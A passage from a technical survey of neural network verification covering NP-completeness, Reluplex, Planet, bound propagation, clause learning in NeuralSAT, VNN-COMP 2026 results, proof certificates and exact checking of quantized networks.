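The proof that the problem is in NP had a similar gap. Being in NP means that every sat answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Katz and colleagues used the satisfying input as the certificate but didn't show that there is always one with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of phases, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked by solving a linear program. The problem is therefore NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange also show that it stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

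*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) still uses a variant of the construction, but without the separate test. Extra ReLUs keep the value of the literal "a" at 0 until the input passes 0.5, then raise it steadily to 1. The value of "not a" falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the input rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 0. An input of 0.5 therefore makes both literals 0, and no real input gives either literal a higher value than the Boolean input it rounds to.

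The translation also makes good test cases for verifiers, because whoever generates the formula can know the right answer in advance. Manino and colleagues built 96 such networks from formulas with up to 144 variables. For the satisfiable formulas, they chose an assignment first, then generated only clauses that it satisfied. For the unsatisfiable ones, they started from the contradiction "x and not x", then repeatedly replaced some clause C with the pair "C or z" and "C or not z", which can't create a solution. Manino proposed a benchmark of the same kind, SAT ReLU, for the field's annual competition. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), it has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and is meant to expose bugs in verifiers.

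### How Reluplex works

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a solver may still do well on the networks people use. Reluplex delays splitting on a ReLU for as long as possible. Its name combines ReLU and simplex, the algorithm it extends.

In the form that SMT solvers use, simplex stores a list of linear equations (the tableau), a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and a current value for each variable. The current values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds. Each equation expresses one *basic* variable in terms of *non-basic* ones. Simplex can change a non-basic variable directly, then use the equations to update the basic ones. To change a basic variable directly, it must first perform a pivot, which solves that variable's equation for one of the non-basic variables and so swaps their roles. If every variable is within its bounds, the current values are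 a solution. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its equation can move it toward the bound it violates, there is no solution.

Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, its input t and its output r. The tableau connects t to the previous layer and r to the next one, but contains nothing that connects t to r. Reluplex keeps a separate list of these pairs and lets them violate r = max(0, t) for a while. It then repeats these steps:

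1. If a variable is out of bounds, fix it as simplex would.
2. If all variables are within bounds but a pair violates the ReLU relation, repair the pair by changing t to match r, or r to match t. This may push another variable out of bounds, which leads back to step 1.
3. If the same pair needs repair too often, split into one case where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive.

The answer is sat as soon as all the bounds and all the pairs hold, and unsat if every case ends in a contradiction.

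On the running query N > 1, the tableau is

```
t1 = x1 − x2
t2 = x2 − x1
y  = r1 + r2
```

with x1 and x2 in [0, 1], and r1 and r2 at least 0. (Katz and colleagues add an auxiliary variable to each equation, which makes no difference here.) Simplex works with ≤ and ≥, so the strict condition y > 1 becomes y ≥ 1 + δ, where δ is an arbitrarily small positive number. All variables start at 0.

| State | x1 | x2 | t1 | t2 | r1 | r2 | y | Problem |
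|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is too small |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 + δ | 0 | 1 + δ | r1 doesn't match t1 |
| C | 1 + δ | 0 | 1 + δ | −1 − δ | 1 + δ | 0 | 1 + δ | x1 is too large |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 + δ | 0 | 1 + δ | r1 doesn't match t1 |

Reluplex gets from A to B by pivoting y with r1, which gives r1 = y − r2, and raising y to its lower bound. In B all the bounds hold, but the first ReLU has input 0 and output 1 + δ. Reluplex repairs it by raising t1. Since t1 is basic, Reluplex must first pivot it with x1, after which the tableau contains x1 = t1 + x2 and t2 = −t1. In C both ReLUs are correct, but x1 is outside the box. Moving x1 back to 1 lowers t1 to 1 and breaks the first ReLU again.

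Further repairs of t1 lead back to C and D. Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU once they have counted five repairs or related pivots for it, a limit they found by experiment. Here each repair takes one pivot and one update, so Reluplex splits during the third repair:

- If the first ReLU is active, then r1 = t1 ≥ 0. Since t2 = −t1, the second ReLU can only output 0, so y = x1 − x2. This is at most 1, a contradiction.
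- If the first ReLU is inactive, then r1 = 0 and y = r2 = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1.

Both cases fail, so the answer is unsat. On N > 0.9, the same run would reach x1 = 0.9 + δ in state C. That value is inside the box, so the run would return sat after one repair and no split.

Reluplex can avoid even the single split on N > 1 if it derives tighter bounds from the tableau. Since t1 and t2 are at most 1, r1 and r2 are too. But y = r1 + r2 must be at least 1 + δ, so r1 and r2 must each be at least δ, and both ReLUs must be active. Then t1 and t2 would both be positive, which contradicts the tableau equation t2 = −t1.

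This bound tightening is important on larger networks. Katz and colleagues found that it often settled all remaining ReLUs after Reluplex had split on about 10% of them. Reluplex also traces each contradiction back to the splits that caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction depends only on the first five, it undoes the last three at once instead of trying their other cases.

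### The aircraft collision networks

The main test case for Reluplex was a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier version used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers approximated the table with 45 neural networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

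Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The first in the table is the one Albarghouthi cites, which sets a limit of 1,500 on the score for doing nothing.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 unsat, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear" is never the worst choice | 36 | 1 unsat, 35 sat | 23 hours |
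| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 42 unsat | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear" | 42 | 42 unsat | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | unsat | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder at least 12,000 feet away: "clear" | 1 | unsat | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
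| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | sat | 11 hours |
| Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | unsat | 28 hours |
| Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: "clear" | 1 | unsat | 5.5 hours |

(Several properties restrict the angles and speeds further. The total for the first row covers the 41 networks that Reluplex finished.)

Reluplex settled all but 5 of the 171 network-property pairs in about ten days of computing time. On the first property, it made 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, a negligible fraction of the possible combinations of ReLU states. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, so most of the 300 ReLUs never needed splitting.

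Whether a sat answer revealed a defect depended on the specification. Katz and colleagues first expected "clear" never to be the worst choice for a distant intruder, but 35 networks violated this property. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory. The counterexample with "weak left" as the previous advisory was a real defect. The network disagreed with the lookup table in that case, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it.

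Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness for one of the networks at five inputs. For one input, Reluplex proved robustness within a radius of 0.01 in 6 seconds, but a radius of 0.1 took about four hours. A larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided. For a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of the network on any two nearby inputs, Reluplex could handle only small networks.

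### The comparison with general solvers

To compare solvers, Katz and colleagues chose two of the networks and eight simple queries, each about whether some output can reach a given value. All eight were satisfiable, and each solver had four hours per query. Yices is another general SMT solver, and Gurobi is a commercial solver for linear and integer programs.

| Solver | Solved (of 8) | Time per solved query |
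|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

The gap is large, but the comparison uses satisfiable queries, which only require finding an input, so it doesn't show how the solvers differ at proving properties. It also doesn't include a numerical search such as XSat or a gradient-based attack, which might well have found these inputs quickly. Part of Reluplex's advantage doesn't come from how it treats ReLUs, because it used floating-point numbers while the SMT solvers calculated with exact fractions. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs.

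Gurobi was fast when it could solve a query without splitting cases, and otherwise ran out of time. The encoding may have contributed to this. It gives each ReLU a variable b that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and uses a very large constant M to switch conditions on and off:

r ≥ 0,   r ≤ t + M(1 − b),   r ≤ M·b,

plus two similar conditions. Integer solvers start by letting b take any value between 0 and 1. With M = 1,000,000 and b = 0.5, a ReLU with input −1 may then output anything up to 499,999, so this first step excludes almost nothing.

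### Planet

Ehlers addressed this weakness in Planet, a solver from the same year. If a ReLU's input t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, Planet replaces the ReLU with three linear conditions:

r ≥ 0,   r ≥ t,   r ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The linear constraints describe the smallest triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU between the input bounds l and u. For l = −1 and u = 1, they allow only the output 0 when the input is −1.

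The triangles alone are enough to settle the running query. Both t1 and t2 lie in [−1, 1], so r1 ≤ (t1 + 1)/2 and r2 ≤ (t2 + 1)/2. Adding these gives y ≤ (t1 + t2)/2 + 1, and t1 + t2 = 0, so y ≤ 1. A single linear program therefore refutes N > 1, whereas plain ranges only give y ≤ 2. For most queries the triangles are not enough, and Planet has to search.

Unlike Reluplex, Planet uses a SAT solver to choose the phases. Before each new guess, it uses a linear program to check whether the phases chosen so far are still possible. Fixing a phase replaces the triangle with the exact line. If the linear program has no solution, Planet looks for a small set of conflicting phases and adds a clause that rules them out. It also derives phases that follow from earlier choices, much as DPLL derives the last remaining literal of a clause. Reluplex doesn't use triangles. It represents each ReLU's input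 and output as a pair of variables, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function during the search.

Planet can also handle max-pooling, a common operation in image networks that outputs the largest of several values. Reluplex would need many extra ReLUs to express it. Convolutional layers are easier to handle because, as Ehlers points out, they are linear layers in which some weights are equal. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, and Marabou, the direct successor of Reluplex, supports many more kinds of layers.

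### Real arithmetic and the solver's own rounding

Reluplex and Planet both depend on real arithmetic. Once the phases are fixed, a real-number network is linear and a linear program can decide the query. Rounding after every operation would make the network nonlinear even with the phases fixed. Real arithmetic also keeps the problem smaller. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and bit-blasting it would take around 50 million gates by the earlier estimates, while the tableau needs about 300 equations. However, the proofs are about the real-number network, and later work found cases where the deployed network behaves differently.

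Reluplex itself also introduces rounding errors because it runs in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues explain that a large network can require millions of pivots and exact fractions would make the solver at least ten times slower. To limit the errors, after every 5,000 pivots they measured how far the current values had drifted from the original equations. If the total drift exceeded 10⁻⁶, they rebuilt the tableau from the original one using a shorter sequence of pivots. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

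They say that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. The rules of Reluplex are sound and complete for the real-number network, but the program that implements them might not be. A wrong sat answer is easy to catch by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but a wrong unsat answer is harder to detect because it comes with no counterexample to test. For instance, the query N ≥ 1 has only the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If rounding errors left the solver with an upper bound of 0.9999999 for y, it would answer unsat and appear to prove the false property N < 1.

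iSAT3 avoids this particular problem by rounding the ends of every interval outwards, so that it never loses a solution. Katz and colleagues suggested two other remedies for future versions of Reluplex, which were to repeat the decisive steps in exact arithmetic or to output a proof that a separate program can check.

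## Clause learning, bound propagation and checkable proofs, 2019 to 2026

Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, but it ran the simplex algorithm at almost every step, and its rounding errors could in principle produce a wrong answer. Most later verifiers rely mainly on bound propagation, which computes linear bounds on every neuron with matrix multiplications, and they split a query into cases only where those bounds are too loose. Some verifiers have since brought SMT techniques back into this design, by learning clauses from failed cases or by outputting proofs that a separate program can check.

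### Marabou

Guy Katz and colleagues released Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, in 2019. Like Reluplex, it combines simplex with case splits on ReLUs, but it also passes bounds from layer to layer, which fixes many ReLUs as active or inactive without any simplex pivots. It can divide the input region into pieces and check them in parallel. Marabou 2.0, released in 2024, added stronger bounding methods, more activation functions and proofs for unsat answers.

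Dividing the input region suits the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In their tests, the 2021 version of Marabou solved 184 of 186 ACAS Xu problems but reported errors on all 203 problems about image networks with 17,000 to 62,000 neurons. Since these were errors and not timeouts, they may be due more to the software than to the method.

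### Linear bounds on a ReLU

Suppose the input t of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The standard linear bounds, which Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, also use, are

αt ≤ max(0, t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the range [−1, 1] it is (t + 1)/2, which is exact at both ends and too high by 0.5 at t = 0. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. Planet's triangle has the same upper side but two lower sides (α = 0 and α = 1), which are both passed to a linear program. Bound propagation uses only one lower line for each ReLU, so it doesn't need the linear program.

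The verifier bounds the output from above by working backwards from the last layer. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative, writes the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeats until only the network's inputs are left. On the running network, adding the two upper lines gives y ≤ 1, the same bound Planet got from a linear program.

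The slope α can decide whether a proof succeeds. Duong and colleagues use a small network with two ReLUs, here A and B:

```
a = max(0, −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)      (ReLU A)
b = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)               (ReLU B)
y = −a + b − 1
```

The inputs are x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 in [−2, 2], and the property is y ≤ 0. The input of A ranges over [−0.5, 2.5] and that of B over [−4, 2], so the upper line for B is (x1 + x2 + 3)/3. Since a has a negative coefficient, it takes its lower line, and the bound becomes

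y ≤ (1/3 + α/2)·x1 + (1/3 − α/2)·x2 − α.

With α = 0 the right-hand side can reach 1, and with α = 1 it can reach 1/6, so neither choice proves the property. With α = 2/3 the coefficient of x2 is 0 and the largest value is exactly 0, which is just enough to prove it. The α-CROWN method searches for such slopes by gradient ascent. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can make the bound looser but not unsound for the real-number network.

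Even the best slopes lose information, because each ReLU is relaxed separately. In the running example, the separate bounds allow r1 = 0.5 and r2 = 0 when x1 = x2, although r1 − r2 always equals x1 − x2. A multi-neuron relaxation adds conditions such as r1 − r2 = x1 − x2, which involve several ReLUs at once. Computing these conditions for the whole network is slow, so Shmuel and Katz compute them for only a few ReLUs, chosen by the heuristics that verifiers normally use to pick the next split. With this addition, Marabou solved 49% more queries about networks that recognise handwritten digits, in 17% less time.

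### Branch and bound

The true maximum of y in the example is −0.5, at the input (1, 2). If the property were y ≤ −0.4, no choice of α would prove it, since the best bound is 0. The verifier then has to split, for instance on B:

- If B is inactive, then b = 0 and y = −a − 1, which is at most −1.
- If B is active, then b = x1 + x2 − 1. With slope 1 for A, this gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5.

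Both cases satisfy the property, and the verifier never had to decide the phase of A. This method, called branch and bound, discards a case when its bounds rule out a violation and splits it again when they don't.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, runs this search on a GPU, which can bound many cases at the same time. The β in the name refers to the way it uses the conditions that splits add. In the running network, t2 = x2 − x1 lies in [−1, 1] at first. In the case where t1 ≥ 0, adding a non-negative multiple of t1 to an upper bound keeps the bound valid:

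t2 ≤ t2 + β·t1 = (1 − β)(x2 − x1).

For β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, so the second ReLU must be inactive. Reluplex derived this from its tableau after a pivot. Here the verifier only has to tune β, which, as with α, it can do by gradient steps. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes (linear conditions that remove impossible points from the relaxation) and uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

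### Phases as Boolean variables

Ordinary branch and bound keeps no information from a case after closing it. NeuralSAT, the verifier that Duong and colleagues introduced in 2023, returns to the DPLL(T) design, which splits the work between a Boolean search and a theory solver. Each ReLU gets a Boolean variable that is true if the ReLU is active. The search guesses values for these variables, and the theory solver checks them with a linear program and bound propagation. Values implied by the bounds go back to the search as theory propagation, and every conflict produces a learned clause. Planet had already learned clauses in 2017, but it relied on linear programs for its bounds.

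On the example with the original property y ≤ 0, NeuralSAT looks for an input with y > 0:

1. With no phases fixed, its bound is y ≤ 1, so a violation is still possible. The search guesses that B is inactive.
2. The bound drops to y ≤ −1, a conflict. NeuralSAT learns the clause "B is active".
3. The clause forces B to be active, so x1 + x2 > 1. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be positive, and the input of A is then at least 0.5. A is therefore active too, although the bound on y is still 0.5.
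4. With both phases fixed, the linear program finds that y > 0 is impossible. There is no guess left to undo, so the answer is unsat.

A clause with one literal saves nothing here, because the search would have tried the other phase of B anyway. The gain comes deeper in the search. In a second example from Duong and colleagues, the solver has guessed at level 3 that v5 is false and at level 6 that v1 is true, and its clauses include

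v1 → v2,   v2 → v4,   v1 → (v3 or v5),   not v3 or not v4.

Guessing that v1 is true forces v2 and then v4. Because v5 is false, the guess also forces v3, which conflicts with v4. Tracing the conflict back gives the clause "not v1 or v5". The guesses at levels 4 and 5 did not contribute to the conflict, so the solver returns straight to level 3 and sets v1 to false. A plain branch-and-bound search could repeat the same conflict for every combination of guesses at levels 4 and 5.

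NeuralSAT derives every phase that its bounds imply. Duong and colleagues note that SMT researchers have advised against such exhaustive propagation, but they measured an average overhead of about 4%. The overhead is presumably low because the solver has to compute the bounds anyway.

### What learned clauses gain

NeuralSAT's main ablation uses 60 robustness problems on image networks, chosen because neither α,β-CROWN nor another strong verifier could solve them within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 of them. Without restarts, which clear all guesses but keep the learned clauses, it solved 38.

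This is only indirect evidence for clause learning, because Duong and colleagues did not test a version with clause learning switched off, and a restart also changes the order of the splits, which could help by itself. They expect that restarts without clauses would achieve little, but they didn't measure it. α,β-CROWN, which does not learn clauses in this way, solved all 60.

The learned clauses were also fairly long, averaging 16 literals on the largest network, which had 62,464 neurons. Duong and colleagues stress that such a clause excludes 2^62448 combinations of phases, but that is only one in 65,536 of all combinations. A solver therefore needs a great many such clauses, or much shorter ones, to make a large difference.

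A later paper on the tool, *NeuralSAT* (2025) by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, gives better evidence for the design as a whole. On the 2024 competition benchmarks, NeuralSAT solved 2,277 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 2,280. NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout, while α,β-CROWN's developers had tuned about ten parameters for each benchmark. With its default settings, α,β-CROWN solved only 60.8% of the ACAS Xu problems, compared with 100% after tuning. By then NeuralSAT also searched in parallel and used integer programming to find ReLUs whose phase never changes, so clause learning was one of several reasons for its results.

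### Reusing conflicts between queries

Users often run a verifier on a series of similar queries. For example, they may use binary search to find the largest radius at which a network is robust around an image, with one query per radius. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to carry clauses over from one query to the next.

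A clause remains valid if the new query only adds restrictions, by shrinking the input region or the set of forbidden outputs. On the running query N > 1, a solver can learn that the first ReLU is not active. This still holds for N > 1.1, and for N > 1 on a smaller box. It is false for N > 0.9, where a solver that reused the clause would miss the counterexample (1, 0). When searching for a radius, a solver can therefore reuse clauses only from queries with a larger radius.

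| Task | Average time without reuse | With reuse | Solved without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius of 1,000 digit images | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 160 | 185 |
| Safety certificates for spacecraft docking, 491 queries | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 489 | 491 |

The speedups are 1.35 and 1.92. The second figure leaves out 189 queries that Marabou solved before any splitting, where reusing conflicts can't help. On a third task, finding a small set of pixels that determines the classification of a traffic sign, reuse reduced the average set size from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although it reached small sets sooner. In the radius task, the solver recorded about 107 conflicts per image, and inherited conflicts led to only eight deductions. A few of those deductions presumably cut off large parts of the search.

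### VNN-COMP 2026

The field's annual competition took place in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists thirteen tools and 3,373 instances in the regular track, where an instance is a network with a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks got 100. These are the first seven tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one that came ninth:

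| Tool | Score | Solved | Sat | Unsat | Incorrect or no valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
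| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced Vibecheck, a newcomer, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines bound propagation, integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. Marabou, which came fourth in 2024, is not on the list.

The penalty column counts both false proofs and sat answers without a valid counterexample, so NeuralSAT's 94 penalties may not all be false proofs. The organisers rerun each counterexample and allow a small tolerance on the outputs. Eighty-six of NeuralSAT's penalties came from a sentence-classification benchmark and eight from SoundnessBench, a set of networks with hidden counterexamples, meant to catch unsound verifiers. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties, largely because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

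SuperSimple runs a gradient-based attack and then bound propagation, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so complete search is needed mainly for proofs (unsat answers).

The competition can't check unsat answers well. It counts an unsat answer as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples the network, optimises from the best samples and answers unsat if it finds no violation. Its author acknowledges that this is unsound, as it was for XSat, but 204 of these answers counted as correct.

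The competition was also the first to use VNN-LIB 2.0. The previous version had no precise grammar, so every team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. All regular benchmarks came in both versions. Four benchmarks in a separate extended track came only in the new version, which can describe properties involving several networks or several runs of one network. One of the four concerns the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks. All 50 of its queries were satisfiable, and four tools found a counterexample for each.

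### Larger networks and transformers

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT all solved every one of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds for each of the first nine, whereas Reluplex had averaged almost three hours per network on its first property. The hardware is very different, so the algorithms account for only part of that gap.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances. It solved 123 of 200 instances on two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Difficulty depends less on the number of parameters than on how many neurons can still behave in different ways within the input region and how tightly linear bounds fit them. Even ordinary ReLU networks can be hard. Of 60 instances from networks trained to be provably robust, 18 of which α,β-CROWN had failed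 to solve within 1,000 seconds, it solved 38.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply computed values together and pass the results through softmax, which involves exponentials. Fixing the phases of the ReLUs therefore doesn't make the network linear. If p and q lie in [0, 1], simple linear bounds on their product are 0 ≤ pq ≤ p. At p = q = 0.5 the product is 0.25, but the bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5, and this gap can grow with every layer.

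One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. The result stands because no other tool found a counterexample. But ACT had ten penalties on other benchmarks, and nobody can check its 200 answers independently. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) continues the research on better bounds, as does ZonoGPT, which Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed the same year to enclose the possible values in large GPT models. The competition's transformers are still tens of thousands of times smaller than a language model with a few billion parameters.

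### Certificates for unsat answers

An unsat answer comes with no counterexample to run, so the user has to trust the verifier. Proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). The verifier can instead output a certificate for a separate program to check. Then only the checker, which is much simpler, has to be correct, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains.

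The certificates use Farkas' lemma, a nineteenth-century idea about linear inequalities that Farkas published in full in 1902. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, states the condition for a system Av ≤ b. A certificate is a list λ of non-negative multipliers with

λᵀA = 0   and   λᵀb < 0.

If some v satisfied the system, multiplying by λ would give 0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible. The lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the system has no solution.

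For the running query N > 1, the relevant conditions are

```
r1 ≤ (t1 + 1)/2
r2 ≤ (t2 + 1)/2
t1 + t2 = 0
r1 + r2 > 1
```

The first two lines add up to r1 + r2 ≤ (t1 + t2)/2 + 1. Adding half of the third line cancels t1 + t2 and leaves r1 + r2 ≤ 1, which contradicts the fourth. The certificate is the list of multipliers 1, 1, 1/2 and 1, and checking it takes a few additions.

Replacing a strict inequality with a non-strict one can leave small violations unchecked. In a worked example, *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) replaces the violation "margin < 0" with "margin ≤ −1/12". The certificate for that query, taken alone, would not exclude a violation smaller than 1/12.

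When the verifier has split on ReLUs, a single list of multipliers is not enough. The proof is then a tree that follows the splits, with one list for each closed case. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, give an example with three inputs in [0, 1]:

f1 = max(0, i1 − i2),   f2 = max(0, 2·i2 + i3),   o = f2 − f1,

and the query o ≤ −2. At the root, the proof notes that 2·i2 + i3 is never negative, so the second ReLU is always active. It then splits on the first one. If that ReLU is inactive, o = f2 ≥ 0. If it is active, o = 3·i2 + i3 − i1, which is at least −1. Neither case allows −2.

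The multipliers also show which phases a contradiction depends on. Suppose a solver has fixed 30 phases in a larger version of the running network, including both t1 > 0 and t2 > 0. The other 28 phases have multiplier 0 in the contradiction with t1 + t2 = 0, so the learned clause needs only two literals. Gokavarapu proves that clauses from such certificates are valid. PICID, a verifier that combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL, learns its clauses this way. It also uses a variant of the method from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) to drop intermediate bounds that a proof doesn't need, which shortens both the proof and the clause.

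### Checking a proof, and what it costs

Checkers avoid the verifier's rounding errors by using exact fractions. The verifier can still use floating-point arithmetic to find its multipliers. Isac and colleagues use a form of the lemma for equations Ax = 0 in which every variable has a lower and an upper bound. Any combination of the equations must equal 0, so the checker forms the combination exactly and computes the largest value that the bounds allow. If this value is below 0, the case is impossible. Slightly wrong multipliers change the combination slightly, but the proof fails only if the error raises the largest value to 0 or more. In the active case above, the largest value is −1, well below that threshold.

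Marabou's first proof checker was part of Marabou. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes a later one with a machine-checked correctness proof, the first of its kind for neural networks. Isac and colleagues say that it lacks basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. PICID instead writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and checks them with Carcara, an existing program. Carcara has not been formally verified, but it is much smaller than the verifier. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID gave one unsound answer in the evaluation, and the proof check identified the steps that might have caused it.

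Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz, who introduced the method in 2022, reported that producing proofs added minimal overhead on ACAS Xu. But the proofs can be large. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network on its first property. A proof with that many closed cases would contain up to 22 million numbers if each case needed one multiplier for each of the roughly 600 equations in PICID's encoding, and the checker would have to process them as exact fractions.

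The bigger drawback at present is having to use a different verifier. PICID outperforms the other tools that produce comparable proofs, but it handles only ReLU networks and builds on Marabou, not on the GPU-based verifiers that lead the VNN-COMP competition. Its proofs also start after preprocessing, so checking them would not catch a mistake in translating the network into equations. VNN-COMP did not require certificates in 2026, but its organisers name them as a long-term goal.

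## Exact checking of quantized and binarized networks, from 2018

Even a proof with a checked certificate usually applies to a version of the network that computes with real numbers. Bit-exact proofs about the deployed network are more practical when the device computes with small integers. Quantization, the conversion of a trained network to such integers, saves memory and energy and is common on phones and embedded devices. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, mention Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, which mainly runs 8-bit networks. The extreme case is a binarized network, in which each weight and activation has only two possible values.

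### Why small integers suit exact solvers

Integer arithmetic has no exponents to align, no NaN and no infinities, and sums and products are exact if they fit in the register. The words are also shorter, so the circuits need fewer gates. By the same rough count as for binary32, an 8-bit multiplication takes 64 AND gates and 56 one-bit adders, or about 340 gates, compared with about 4,000 in binary32. A neuron with 100 inputs needs about 46,000 gates instead of 550,000.

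The order of addition doesn't affect an integer sum unless a register saturates, meaning it stops at its largest or smallest value. Suppose a signed 8-bit register, which holds −128 to 127, has to compute 100 + 100 − 100. If it saturates, working left to right gives 127 − 100 = 27, while doing the subtraction first gives 100. If it wraps around instead, the first sum becomes −56, but the final result is still 100. Devices usually add in 32-bit registers, which are wide enough to avoid both saturation and wraparound, so one proof covers every order of addition.

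### One 8-bit neuron as a formula

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) introduced the first complete method for checking networks with several bits per number. The method represents a real number a by rounding 2^F · a to an integer, where F is the number of fraction bits. With F = 4, for example, 0.8 becomes 13, which stands for 13/16 = 0.8125.

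Take a neuron with weights 0.8 and −1.3, bias 0.3, and an activation function that clips its output to the range from 0 to 6. The integers for the weights and the bias are 13, −21 and 5, and the upper limit becomes 96. For the inputs 2.5 and 0.75, which become 40 and 12, the neuron computes its output in four steps:

1. Multiply and add. The sum is 13 × 40 − 21 × 12 = 268.
2. Rescale. Both factors of each product were scaled up by 16, so the sum has one factor of 16 too many. Dividing by 16 gives 16.75, and rounding down gives 16.
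3. Add the bias, which gives 21.
4. Clip. Since 21 is between 0 and 96, it stays the same.

The result stands for 21/16 = 1.3125, while the real-number neuron outputs 1.325.

The same neuron can be written in QF_BV, SMT-LIB's quantifier-free logic of bit-vectors (bit strings of fixed length that can represent integers):

```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x1 (_ BitVec 8))
(declare-const x2 (_ BitVec 8))
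(define-fun s () (_ BitVec 17)
  (bvadd (bvmul (_ bv13 17) ((_ sign_extend 9) x1))
         (bvmul (bvneg (_ bv21 17)) ((_ sign_extend 9) x2))))
(define-fun t () (_ BitVec 17)
  (bvadd (bvashr s (_ bv4 17)) (_ bv5 17)))
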